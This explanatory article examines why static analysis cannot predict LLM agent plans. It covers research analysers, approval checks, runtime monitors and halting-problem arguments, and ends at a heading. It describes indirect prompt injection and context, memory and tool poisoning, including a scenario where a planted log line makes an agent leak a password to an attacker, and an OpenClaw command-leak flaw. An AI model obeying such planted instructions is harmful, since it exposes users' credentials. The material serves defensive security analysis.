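# The limits of static analysis for LLM agent plans, and how context poisoning steers them

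## How does an LLM agent turn a request into a plan?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. Most of the actions are calls to tools, which are functions for jobs like searching documents, changing settings, sending messages or running code. Companies use agents to write software and handle customer support, among many other tasks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output (for example, by calling a function the model selected) and puts the result into the next prompt.

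A plan is the ordered steps an agent takes or intends to take for a task. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the steps in advance as source code. This makes static analysis possible, which means working out what a program may do by examining its code without running it. For example, a static analyser can warn that text from a web form may reach a database command before anyone has used the form. An agent's source code doesn't contain such a list of steps. The model chooses them during the task based on the text it is given, some of which outsiders write. Someone reading the code therefore can't follow the plan past the point where the program calls the model, and someone who controls part of the text can influence which systems the agent accesses. The claim that agent plans "cannot be statically analysed" is roughly right for open-ended agents but wrong for some restricted designs.

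Only some programs that use a language model work this way. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, developers fix the path in code and call models at set points along it, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and use of tools. The guide recommends agents for open-ended problems, where developers can't predict the number of steps or write the plan into code beforehand.

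### The loop

Suppose a company runs an operations agent, and an engineer types this request: find out why last night's billing report failed (ticket 4127) and fix it. The agent has six tools. `read_ticket` opens an entry in the fault-tracking system, `read_log` returns what a job recorded while it ran, and `search_wiki` searches the staff handbook. `edit_config` changes a job's settings, `read_secret` fetches a password from the credential store, and `send_message` writes to a colleague. The credential store is a sensitive system, meaning one whose misuse does serious harm. So are the live settings of a billing job. The program that drives all this can be very short:

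```
context = system_prompt + tool_descriptions + memory + request
repeat:
    action = model(context)
    if action is a final reply: show it and stop
    result = run(action.tool, action.input)
    context = context + action + result
```

Commercial agents have these same lines at their core, with far more code around them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex CLI, OpenAI's software agent that runs on a user's own machine. The program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies without requesting a tool call. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with the previous one, unchanged,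 so a line that the agent read at step two is normally still there at step forty.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, put the choice of an action into a formula, here without its minor subscripts:

```
a_t ~ π(m_t, {d_k})
```

The letter `t` counts the steps. `a_t` is the action at step `t`, either a reply in words or a tool together with the input for it. `m_t` is the agent's state at that moment, which covers the conversation, the actions so far and the results that came back. `d_k` is the description of tool `k`, and the curly brackets mean the descriptions of all the tools on offer. `π` is the language model in its role as planner: given the state and the descriptions, it assigns a probability to every possible next action. The sign `~` means "drawn from", so the same context can lead to different actions on different occasions. Once the tool has run, the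 state changes:

```
m_{t+1} = f(m_t, a_t, y_{t+1})
```

Here `y_{t+1}` is whatever the tool returned, including any error message, and `f` is the rule that updates the state with the latest action and result.

In the simplest agents, `f` appends each new step to the history. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) formalises this design, in which the full history grows every round until the model selects a special "stop" action. But models accept only a limited amount of text at once, so products compress the history. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has the model summarise its history and then continues from the summary and the five most recently opened files. In such a product, `f` itself calls the model, so the code also leaves open which facts reach the next step.

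Tool results pass through `f`, which may shorten or drop them. The tool descriptions bypass `f` and go into every choice, including the descriptions of tools the agent never uses. `π` receives text about the billing job rather than the job itself, so if that text is wrong, the agent still acts on it.

### Two clean runs

Initially, `m_0` holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the engineer's request. The request gives a ticket number but no cause, so the likely first action, `a_0`, is `read_ticket` on 4127. The ticket comes back as `y_1`: the job `billing-nightly` stopped at 02:10 and produced no report. The context now contains the job's name, and `a_1` is `read_log` on that job. The last line of the log is "export timed out after 300 seconds". The agent searches the wiki for billing export timeouts and finds a page that recommends a limit of 900 seconds at the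 end of the month. It calls `edit_config` to raise the limit. It has no tool for restarting the job, so it uses `send_message` to ask the on-call engineer to do so, then writes a closing reply, which ends the loop. The agent has made five tool calls, none of them to `read_secret`.

In another run, the code, the model, the request and the ticket are the same, but one line of the log now reads "login to billing database refused: password version 6 has expired". The first two actions are the same as before because `m_0` and `m_1` are the same, but `m_2` is different, so the plans diverge there. The agent searches the wiki for expired database passwords. According to the handbook page, staff should look up the current password version in the credential store and enter its number in the job's settings. So the agent calls `read_secret`, finds that version 7 is current, changes the setting with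 `edit_config` and messages the engineer on call.

Nothing went wrong in the password run, since everyone who contributed text was honest and the repair needed the secret. But whether the agent opened the credential store depended on a line in a log file, and the program would have been the same either way.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a developer asks an agent to investigate why a service keeps crashing. The agent starts with the source code and the tests, discovers that the crash happens only in production, and needs a log file that the developer had not mentioned. Only the log shows which files it must read, change or run next. Replanning means changing the remaining steps based on the results of earlier ones, and the paper argues that debugging requires it because every patch changes what the next failure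 looks like. The billing example supports this on a small scale, since the agent could not have chosen between a longer time limit and a new password before it had read the log.

### Three forms of plan

In the loop above, the model plans as it chooses actions, without a separate planning module. It splits the task into subtasks (find the failure, find its cause, repair it, tell someone), and their order depends largely on what each step needs. For example, `read_log` needs a job name, which the ticket supplies, and a useful wiki search needs the error message. Xiang and colleagues define a step as an action with its inputs and outputs, and a plan as an ordered sequence of steps or, more generally, a directed graph with arrows from each step to the steps that depend on it.

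Larger systems divide the subtasks among several agents. A lead agent keeps the overall plan and assigns parts of it to subagents, each with a fresh context. According to Anthropic, a subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and return a summary of one or two thousand. The lead agent then plans its next step from the summary, without reading the material it summarizes.

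Some agents write their plan out as a checklist. For the billing task, it might read "look at the ticket and the log, find the cause, fix it, inform the owner." Codex has a built-in tool, `update_plan`, that the model uses to record and revise such a list. A person can read the list quickly, but nothing in the basic loop checks the next tool call against it. In the model in *Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent either revises or reuses its current plan at each step, then selects an action based on the plan and the whole history, so the checklist is only one input to the choice. The checklist is also vague about the most important steps, since "find the cause, fix it" describes both the timeout run and the password run.

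A structured program is much more exact:

```
ticket = read_ticket(4127)
log    = read_log(ticket.job)
page   = search_wiki(log.error)
edit_config(ticket.job, page.recommended_setting)
send_message(ticket.owner, "Setting changed, please rerun")
```

If the agent has to write this plan before it starts, and a separate program then executes it line by line, anyone can check, for example, that the plan uses five tools, that `read_secret` is not among them, and that text from the wiki determines the new setting. The plan can repair the timeout but not the expired password, which needs a call that the plan does not contain. Its author could add branches for expired passwords and full disks, but has to think of each fault beforehand.

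Most open-ended agents don't need a checklist or a program. Without one, the plan is just the sequence of actions the agent chooses, `a_0`, then `a_1`, and so on, with later choices depending on earlier results. The plan is complete only when the loop stops, and by then the agent has already carried it out, so there is no plan for an inspector to approve in advance.

A policy, unlike a plan in any of these forms, is a rule that defines which actions or flows of information an agent is allowed. Xiang and colleagues treat it as a test that accepts or rejects each proposed step based on what has happened so far. In one of their examples, an agent may start a money transfer only if the recipient is a verified contact. For the operations agent, a policy might restrict `edit_config` to the job named in the ticket. Both clean runs comply with that rule, though their plans differ.

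### What goes into the context, and who writes it

The context is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next action. In the operations agent, it has six parts, which come from different people.

| Part of the context | What it holds here | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions, such as "repair failed jobs and keep owners informed" | The developer, and in some products the model's supplier |
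| Request | The engineer's sentence about the billing report | The user |
| Tool metadata | Names, descriptions and parameter notes of the six tools | Whoever supplies each tool, which may be an outside company |
| Retrieved text | Pages from the wiki | Every employee with editing rights |
| Tool results | Tickets, log lines, error messages | Anyone who can file a ticket, and anyone whose input a program copies into its log |
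| Memory | Notes from earlier repairs | The agent, drawing on anything it read at the time |

Retrieved text and tool results overlap, because some systems look up relevant documents before the model makes its first choice, while others leave the model to fetch them with a tool such as `search_wiki`. Log files deserve more suspicion than they usually get. If the billing job logs the name of each customer whose invoice it processes, and customers type their own names into a sign-up form, a customer can get text to the agent without an account on any internal system.

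Codex is a real product that combines these parts. According to Bolin, its prompt starts with a system message, the tool definitions and the model's basic instructions. Next come a description of the file and network permissions, any instructions from the developer or the user's own files, the current folder, and finally the user's message. Each item after the opening has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Roles guide the model but don't enforce this priority. NIST attributes the underlying weakness to generative models combining the data and instruction channels. A developer's instruction and a line from a log both arrive as text, and the model has to work out which to obey.

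Tool metadata often comes from outside the program, though it can look like part of the code. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard interface through which agents use tools on other people's servers, lets a server label each tool with hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. The specification requires client programs to treat these hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted. A server can also change its list of tools during a conversation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance by the cyber security agencies of five countries, warns that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

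Memory is text that an agent stores, sometimes in a simple file of notes, and later puts back into its context, often in another session. The operations agent might record that month-end exports need 900 seconds and then skip the wiki search next month. Attackers can also plant text in memory, because ordinary conversation controls what many systems remember. MITRE D3FEND's *Memory*, an entry in a public knowledge base of attacks and defences, describes attackers who plant instructions this way to make them last into future sessions.

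Indirect prompt injection, the best-known abuse of this openness, hides instructions in outside material that the agent reads as part of its work, such as a web page, an email or a ticket. The attacker needs what NIST calls resource control, the ability to modify something the model will take in at run time, but doesn't need direct access to the agent. The victim is often the user who gave the agent the task.

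Context poisoning is the wider term for placing false or hostile content in any part of an agent's context, as instructions or as false facts. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* stresses that an attacker can use it to change an agent's behaviour lastingly, through memory or through earlier messages in the same thread. D3FEND also has *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, which covers altered tool descriptions and parameters, and *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which covers documents that an attacker leaves where an agent's tools will find them. Such a document may contain commands or just false information. For example, a wiki page that names the wrong password for the billing job contains no instruction for a filter to catch, but the agent would still fetch that password.

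## What can be learned about an agent by reading its code?

The operations agent's code shows a good deal about the agent, including which tools it has, what each tool does and where the tool's results go, but it doesn't contain the agent's plan. What static analysis can recover is easiest to see by starting with a program that contains no language model.

### Following data through ordinary code

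This is a small piece of a website where customers look up their invoices:

```
def invoice_query(customer, verbose):
    if verbose:
        print("building the query")
    return "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + customer + "'"

name = web_form("name")
database.execute(invoice_query(name, False))
```

A static analyser builds two maps from the code. The control map shows which line can run after which. At an `if`, the analyser generally follows both branches, because it can't determine which one a future run will take. The data map shows which values can influence which others. Here, a visitor's text passes from `web_form` to `name` to `customer`, and then into a database command. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by their own command could make the database run it.

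Taint analysis finds flaws like this by tracing whether data from an untrusted source can reach a dangerous operation, called a sink. The analyser marks the form's text as tainted, carries the mark along every arrow of the data map, and raises an alarm if the mark reaches `database.execute`. When the data passes through a function, the analyser needs a dataflow summary, a statement of which inputs can influence which outputs. It derives the summary for `invoice_query` from the function's body: `customer` influences the result and `verbose` does not. Every call along the path needs a summary, because a single missing one can make the analyser lose track of the data.

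When a function's body is missing or hard to follow, specialists have to construct the summary of its behavior themselves. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that did this for web requests, Android apps and calls between programming languages.

No method can determine exactly what every program can do, so an analyser that must not miss any behaviour also includes some that never occur. This is called over-approximation. An over-approximate analysis can prove that a program never does something, but not that it will. For example, if the analysis finds no path from a web form to the database, the program has none. If it does find one, the path may be real, or it may be one the program never takes.

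### The gap at the model call

Now suppose the programmers let a language model write the query:

```
name = web_form("name")
query = model("Write a database query for the invoices of " + name)
database.execute(query)
```

The analyser has to determine whether `name` influences `query`, but the source code shows only that the program sends text to a model and gets text back, not how the input affects the output. Xu and colleagues also explain why nobody can simply write the summary by hand, as they might for an awkward library function. A model may copy an input word for word, paraphrase it, reduce it to a yes or no, or ignore it, depending on the rest of the prompt. The same variable can therefore affect the output of one call but not another. A single summary for `model` would be wrong for some calls, so each place that calls the model needs its own.

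Without a summary, the analyst has to assume either that everything flows through the model or that nothing does. According to Xu and colleagues, the widely used analysers CodeQL and Semgrep never treat a model's reply as a source of taint, so they miss any attack that passes through the model. Treating every reply as tainted catches those attacks but also raises an alarm wherever a program uses a reply for something dangerous.

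The operations agent has one such call, `action = model(context)`, and everything passes through it. The only safe assumption for an open-ended agent is that everything in the context flows into the action, so any ticket, log line, wiki page or tool description can influence the choice of any tool and the input it receives. Assuming that nothing flows would mean the engineer's request has no influence on what the agent does, which is absurd. The safe assumption is also close to the truth, since the two clean runs diverged because of one log line.

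### Estimating the summary by experiment

PRISM, Xu and colleagues' system, replaces the missing summary with an estimate from observed behaviour. They started with Python programs on GitHub that call language models. For each call, an analysis agent reconstructed the prompt, filled its placeholders (the blanks in the prompt) with plausible values, ran it and kept the output. This gave 8,119 pairs, each with one placeholder and the output it may have influenced.

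PRISM then classified what happened to the placeholder in each pair. Two authors drew up 15 labels from information flow theory and added ten after reviewing 200 pairs. The 25 labels cover five degrees of preservation: what survives is the wording, the meaning, a summary, only a signal such as a score, or nothing. They also separate prose from structured data and from executable output, such as code or shell commands. Three models from different companies labelled all the pairs, and PRISM kept every label that at least two of them chose. The models' agreement was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

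Four labels mean that the content did not come through: the model ignored it, refused to use it, lacked the context to use it or lacked the ability. PRISM counts a placeholder as blocked only if all its labels are among those four. By that rule 7% of the pairs were blocked, so assuming that everything flows is right about 93% of the time for this half of the path, from the input to the model's reply.

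The other half of the path runs from the model's reply to a dangerous operation. To test the whole path, Xu and colleagues took 62 files containing such operations and formed 353 pairs, each with a placeholder and an operation. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the placeholder could get content through the model to the operation. They judged this possible in 110 pairs and impossible in 243.

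The paper scores each method by F1, which combines precision (P), the share of alarms that are right, and recall (R), the share of real cases that raise an alarm.

```
F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)
```

F1 lies nearer to the lower of the two, so a method can't score well just by flagging everything. An analyser that assumes everything flows raises 353 alarms, of which 110 are right. Its precision is 110/353, or 31.2%, its recall is 100%, and its F1 is 2 × 0.312 × 1 / 1.312, or about 47.5%. An analyser that assumes nothing flows raises no alarms and finds none of the 110. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

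| Method | Real cases found, of 110 | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume everything flows | 110 | 243 | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Best baseline: a model reads the code and judges the whole path | 75 | 54 | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM's labels, then a model checks the path from reply to operation | 103 | 39 | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

(The paper's error analysis mentions 17 misses and 17 false alarms, which doesn't fit its own precision and recall.)

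PRISM is more useful than either blanket assumption, but the labels probably explain only part of the improvement. The method that assumes everything flows also doesn't check whether the reply reaches the operation, while PRISM has a model read the code to check this. If the labels block around 7% of placeholders, they can hardly explain most of the drop from 243 false alarms to 39. The comparison with the best baseline is fairer, because that baseline also has a model read the code. But PRISM splits the problem into two easier questions, which may help regardless of the labels.

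A more serious problem for security is that the labels describe what models did with ordinary values. A model that ignores a settings field containing "blue" may not ignore instructions in the same field. The reviewers judged that four of the 30 test cases labelled "ignored", some of which also had other labels, could carry an attack to the dangerous operation. Xu and colleagues therefore make their guarantee that PRISM misses no real flow conditional on the labels being right. PRISM also must run the prompts to get its labels, so its summary comes from experiments on a model as well as from the code.

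The gain would be smaller for the operations agent. PRISM helps most when a program has many separate prompts, some with blanks that never affect the output. The agent has a single prompt that grows at every step, and each part of it is meant to inform the next action. Most labels for that prompt would show that the content does affect the output, so the analyst would learn little beyond the assumption that "everything flows".

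### A message that may become a command

Xu and colleagues use a real case from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can run shell commands, the typed instructions that control an operating system. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-22175 in the public catalogue of software flaws, and OSV's *CVE-2026-22175* (2026) rates its severity as 7.1, or "high". According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22175 Detail*, the official US record, versions before 2026.2.23 let users approve a command permanently, but the stored approval could cover a wrapper program that can launch other commands. An attacker could then run a different command through the same wrapper without a new request for approval.

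In the paper's version of the attack, someone sends the assistant a message containing a command that would print the computer's password file, and the program puts the message into the prompt. If the model replies with a call to the command tool, the program runs the command and the passwords leak. If the model just writes that somebody has asked for the passwords, nothing runs. The code is the same in both cases. An analyser can trace the message to the prompt, and a tool call from the model's reply to the operating system, but it can't determine whether the model will respond to the message with a tool call.

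Xu and colleagues tested PRISM on six OpenClaw flaws, each before and after its repair. PRISM classified all 12 versions correctly, while an analysis that assumed everything flows through a model call wrongly flagged the six repaired versions too. These six were the only flaws that still worked when the researchers tried to reproduce every closed prompt-injection flaw in the project with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They credit the models' safety training for stopping the others. The dataflow summary of a model call can therefore change when a company switches models, even if the program's code stays the same.

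### Mapping what an agent may do

An analyst who accepts that everything flows through the model can still map the rest of the program. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents built with frameworks, the code libraries that supply a ready-made agent loop. In such programs, a developer gives the agent a tool with a line like `tools=[send_email]`. Ordinary analysers treat this as a list with one item. AgentFlow recognises 143 such constructs across five frameworks, so it interprets the line to mean that the agent may call `send_email`, choose its inputs and read its result.

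From these facts AgentFlow draws an agent dependency graph. The points of the graph are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory stores and controls such as approval steps. Three sets of lines connect them:

- Component lines show which prompt, model, tools and memory belong to each agent.
- Control arrows show which agent may call which tool or hand the task to another agent, and whether an approval step stands in between.
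- Data arrows show where information may travel, for instance from a tool's result back to the agent, or from one agent to another through shared memory.

The paper's worked example has a research agent that can search the web and hand over to a second agent, which can send email once a person approves. AgentFlow can't determine from the code whether the research agent will search or hand over, or whether the second agent will send anything, so it over-approximates by drawing an arrow for each possibility.

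AgentFlow then searches the graph for "prompt-to-tool risks". It reports a prompt, an agent and a sensitive tool together if data from the prompt can reach the agent, the agent can call the tool, and the agent's context can enter the tool's inputs. Wang and colleagues ran this search on 5,399 programs from GitHub and found such risks in 238 (4.4%), with 4,357 separate findings. The most common danger was sending data to the outside (129 programs), followed by file access (74), database queries (42) and running commands or code (41). Half of the programs took under 15 seconds each to analyse.

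Two of the paper's authors checked 100 of the reports against the source code and judged 73 to be correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path existed but led to a fairly harmless tool, such as a calculator or one that only reads local files. They also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks, most of which involved custom command tools or tools attached only at runtime. These are good results for mapping possible paths, but a "correct" report means only that the code lets a prompt influence a dangerous tool. The check didn't include running the agents to see whether a model would take that path.

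Wang and colleagues exclude from their scope finished, general-purpose products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, as well as agents that people assemble without writing code. They add that AgentFlow does worse on programs whose developers wrote their own agent structure. The operations agent, with its short home-made loop, is one of these programs.

### From a possible path to a real flaw

Code often contains a dangerous operation for good reason. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) illustrates this with three tools that each run a shell command. The first runs the command the agent supplies, the second overwrites the agent's input with a fixed command, and the third checks the agent's command against a list of permitted ones. A search for dangerous operations flags all three, although the agent has no influence over what the second tool runs and only limited influence over what the third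 runs.

Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, therefore builds a small graph around each dangerous operation, recording where its input may come from and which safeguards are visible nearby. Across 67 code repositories, it found 23,866 candidate operations. It traced the input to a source relevant to the agent for 41% of them and found signs of a safeguard for 13%. These candidates aren't vulnerabilities. The graph's arrows have names like "may depend on" and "may guard", and Cui warns that they don't prove that an attacker can reach the operation or that the safeguard works. The analyser mostly analyses local code, so it can also miss a link or a safeguard elsewhere in the program.

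Cui separately reproduced 22 security-sensitive behaviours from 13 of the repositories under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure to the developers, and the other 20 had protections or limits on their use that kept them from qualifying as vulnerabilities. The 22 are not a random sample of the 23,866, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the candidates are dangerous. They do show that an agent can perform a sensitive action on request without that being a flaw.

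Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, examined the ordinary code around the model in OpenClaw, a product that AgentFlow leaves out. This code assembles prompts, dispatches tool calls and checks permissions. They wrote rules for CodeQL and Semgrep based on 229 published OpenClaw flaws and tested them on 217 later ones. Recall rose from 13.8% to 75.1% for CodeQL and from 21.7% to 66.8% for Semgrep. The scoring was generous, since an alarm anywhere in a file that the repair had changed counted as a success. On the current version of OpenClaw, each tool produced more than 3,400 findings, and only six of the 50 that the team checked were correct.

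The rules did best on mistakes that follow a recognisable pattern, such as opening a file without checking where its path leads. They did poorly where security depends on what the owner intended. For example, an analyser can't tell that a list of forbidden commands is missing an entry unless somebody supplies the complete list. Similarly, in CVE-2026-22175, the approval check failed to recognise certain wrappers.

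### The operations agent as a graph

The same kind of map for the operations agent is small enough to draw:

```
  system prompt, request, tool descriptions, memory
                        |
                        v
   +---------------->  model
   |                    |
   |                    |  may call, in any order and any number of times
   |                    v
   |      read_ticket    read_log       search_wiki
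   |      read_secret    edit_config    send_message ---> a colleague
   |                    |
   +----- results ------+
```

The graph contains a path from `read_secret` through the results to the model, and from the model to `send_message`. If a taint analyser treats the password as secret and the outgoing message as a sink, it will report that the password may reach the message. The report is accurate, but it applies to every agent that has these two tools and this loop, whatever its instructions are and however well its model behaves.

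In a third run, unlike the two clean ones, an attacker has planted an instruction in the log for the agent to quote the new password in its message and address the message to an account the attacker can read.

| Run | Tool calls, in order | Password in the message? |
|---|---|---|
| Export timed out | `read_ticket`, `read_log`, `search_wiki`, `edit_config`, `send_message` | No |
| Password expired | `read_ticket`, `read_log`, `search_wiki`, `read_secret`, `edit_config`, `send_message` | No |
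| Attacker's line in the log | `read_ticket`, `read_log`, `search_wiki`, `read_secret`, `edit_config`, `send_message` | Yes |

All three runs follow arrows in the graph. The last two make the same calls in the same order and differ only in the message's text and recipient, which the model writes during the run. With six tools, the code permits 6⁶, or 46,656, different sequences of six calls. Static analysis cannot show that one sequence is more likely than another, because the choice depends on the ticket, the log and the model.

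### What holds for every run

The graph is most informative where an arrow is missing, because the agent cannot make that call. The operations agent has no payment tool, so nothing written in a log can make it call one. An analyst can establish this without knowing anything about the model. But the guarantee covers only direct calls. If the billing job charges customers by itself, the agent might still cause a payment indirectly through `edit_config`. A tool that runs arbitrary shell commands, like OpenClaw's, removes most of the value of such guarantees, because the agent can use it to do anything the user's account can do.

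Approval steps can give similar guarantees. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks agents whose developers have laid out the permitted steps as an explicit graph. To check whether the agent always needs a person's approval before using a sensitive tool, Agentproof deletes the approval steps from the graph and searches forward from the start. If the search still reaches the tool, some path avoids approval, and Agentproof prints that path. If it doesn't, every permitted path to the tool includes a person's approval. The same search finds dead ends, such as a branch for drafting replies that a developer forgot to connect to the step that sends them.

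Agentproof can also check rules about order, such as a rule that the agent must not send a message after reading a secret unless a person has approved. The checker tracks two possible states, "clear" and "secret read without approval", and searches every combination of step and state. For the operations agent, it would quickly find a violation in which the agent reads the secret, returns to the model, and sends the message. A developer could fix this by adding an approval step before `send_message`. The check would then pass for all runs, but the engineer would also have to approve the harmless message in the password run, since the rule covers that run too.

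Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had built themselves. It found structural defects in 27% of them and a missing human approval in 55%, but these rates describe the test set, not agents in general use. Checking a graph of up to 5,000 steps took less than a second. Agentproof doesn't examine what the model writes, so it doesn't cover prompt injection. Its results apply only to the graph it checked, so if the program changes the graph during a run, the new graph needs its own check. A Model Context Protocol server that changes its tools mid-conversation could cause such a change.

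Code can also show whether an agent is sure to stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for loops that can keep calling models or tools without a firm limit. Its analyser, IAL-Scan, doesn't count an exit as a limit if it depends on what the model writes, because the model may never write it. For example, when the model gives an empty reply in one assistant published by NVIDIA, the program adds a reminder to the conversation and calls the model again, with no cap on the number of attempts. IAL-Scan flagged 340 suspicious loops in 6,549 repositories, and a language model then narrowed these to 74. The authors confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

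The operations agent's loop has the same defect, since it ends only when the model chooses to give a final reply. A cap is easy to add:

```
repeat at most 50 times:
    action = model(context)
    ...
```

Anyone reading the code can now see that the agent makes at most 50 tool calls per request, even if an attacker writes the entire log. The cap doesn't restrict which calls the agent makes, and the attack in the table needs only six.

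The missing payment tool, the approval step and the cap guarantee limits on which systems the agent can touch and under what conditions, whatever the model chooses. They don't show which of the remaining plans the agent will follow. Static analysis can reveal more about a structured plan, but an analyst still needs to see tonight's log to know whether the operations agent will open the credential store tonight.

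## Is predicting an agent's plan impossible or only impractical?

If an agent can write and run any program without limits, no method can predict in every case whether it will open the credential store. If its context, number of steps and tools are all limited, prediction is possible in principle, but the agent might read far too many different texts for anyone to check them all. Most agents in use are limited in this way, although several papers on agent security base their arguments on the unlimited case.

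### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find a method that takes any program and correctly answers, in finite time, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose somebody had one, named `halts`. A programmer could then write this:

```
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
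```

If `halts` answers "yes", the program runs forever. If it answers "no", the program stops. Both answers are wrong, so `halts` can't exist.

The question "will this agent ever call `read_secret`?" is just as hard if the agent can run code. Give the operations agent a seventh tool, `run_code`, which executes any program the model writes and lets that program call the other tools. The model might write this one:

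```
run(P)        # P is any program that calls no tools
read_secret("billing-database")
```

This program reads the secret if P stops, and otherwise never does. Anyone with a perfect method for predicting calls to `read_secret` could therefore use it to find out whether any given P stops. Nobody can do that for every P, so the perfect method doesn't exist. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the same construction, with a program that solves a puzzle and then opens a safe. In one example, P searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes. No such number exists if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but the conjecture was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026. The program is a few lines long and easy to read, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

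Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. A semantic property depends on what a program does rather than on its text, and a non-trivial one holds for some programs and not for others. Calling `read_secret` at some point is a semantic property, whereas containing the word `read_secret` is a property of the text that a search can check. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general proof in a few lines, replacing the last line of the program above with any behaviour that has the property in question.

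The theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program, but it still allows certainty about a particular program. For example, the guarantee that the original operations agent can't call a payment tool still holds.

### Are agents really that powerful?

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to agents in *SoK*, a survey of research on trust and authorisation in agents. They write that agent loops with external memory and recursive tool use are Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. They conclude that predicting whether an agent will take a given sensitive action is "mathematically equivalent to the Halting Problem". In their proof, they imagine an agent that must, under its system prompt, ignore all outside instructions, simulate a program, and delete the root directory if and only if the program stops.

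This proof assumes an agent that simulates any program without error for as long as the program runs. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a similar result for a recipient that carries out every program exactly, and warns that an agent doesn't become such a recipient just by reading documents. The survey's support for Turing completeness is also weak, because the only work it cites for this is, judging by its title, about security attacks on language models.

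A model with a finite context is much weaker than the proof requires. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that such a model, with randomness switched off, is equivalent to a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. This is because a finite vocabulary and a finite context length allow only finitely many contexts. The paper classifies agents that alternate reasoning with tool calls, a pattern known as ReAct, as pushdown automata, which are finite-state machines with a stack for unfinished subtasks. Textbook algorithms can determine whether either kind of machine will ever reach a given state. An agent becomes Turing complete once it can query an unlimited external memory in a way that depends on earlier queries. *Are Agents Just Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats an agent's memory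 as the feature that determines its computing power.

The survey's claim is false if the operations agent has its original six tools, a cap of 50 calls, a limited context and a limit on the length of each tool's result. An analyst with unlimited time could feed the model every possible request, ticket, log and wiki page and note whether any run called `read_secret`. This would include some texts that the tools never return, but it would eventually finish. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) counts even this as static analysis, because its definition covers any simulation that is sure to end with a yes or no.

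The claim is true of the version with `run_code` if the programs it writes have no limits on time or memory. Real computers do have limits, so an analyst with enough time could settle any question about a program running on one by working through every state. But `m` bits of memory have `2^m` possible states, and Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take on the order of `2^m` steps on some program. For one kilobyte of memory, that is about 10^2466 steps.

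### Checking before a run and during it

Hamlen and colleagues showed that a static analysis, which must accept or reject each program in finite time before it runs, can exactly enforce only decidable policies. "Stops within 100 steps" is decidable because the analyser can simulate 100 steps on every possible input of that length, but "eventually stops" is undecidable. The analyser can still block every program that runs forever by enforcing the 100-step limit, but it then also rejects every program that stops after more than 100 steps.

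A monitor works during the run and intervenes when a forbidden action is about to happen, so it doesn't have to predict the action in advance. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must never overwrite the part of a disk that starts the computer. No static analysis can decide for every program whether it obeys this rule, but a monitor can enforce the rule by stopping each program just before a forbidden write. For the operations agent, the monitor would check each action at the line `result = run(action.tool, action.input)` and refuse any call to `read_secret`.

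A monitor can allow a harmless command that lists files and block a later one that deletes them. This also answers a second argument in the survey, where Shi and colleagues say that checks on individual actions fail because the listing may prepare for the deletion, so the checker would have to predict the whole run. The monitor needs to foresee the rest of the run only if no later step is recognisably forbidden.

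Monitors have limits too. They can't enforce a rule that a program must eventually stop, because at every moment it might still do so. They also can't enforce a rule that a program must behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file didn't exist, because that requires comparing two runs and only one takes place. Hamlen and colleagues show that rewriting the program can enforce the second rule, for instance by removing the file from every directory listing the program receives.

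### The theorems of November 2026

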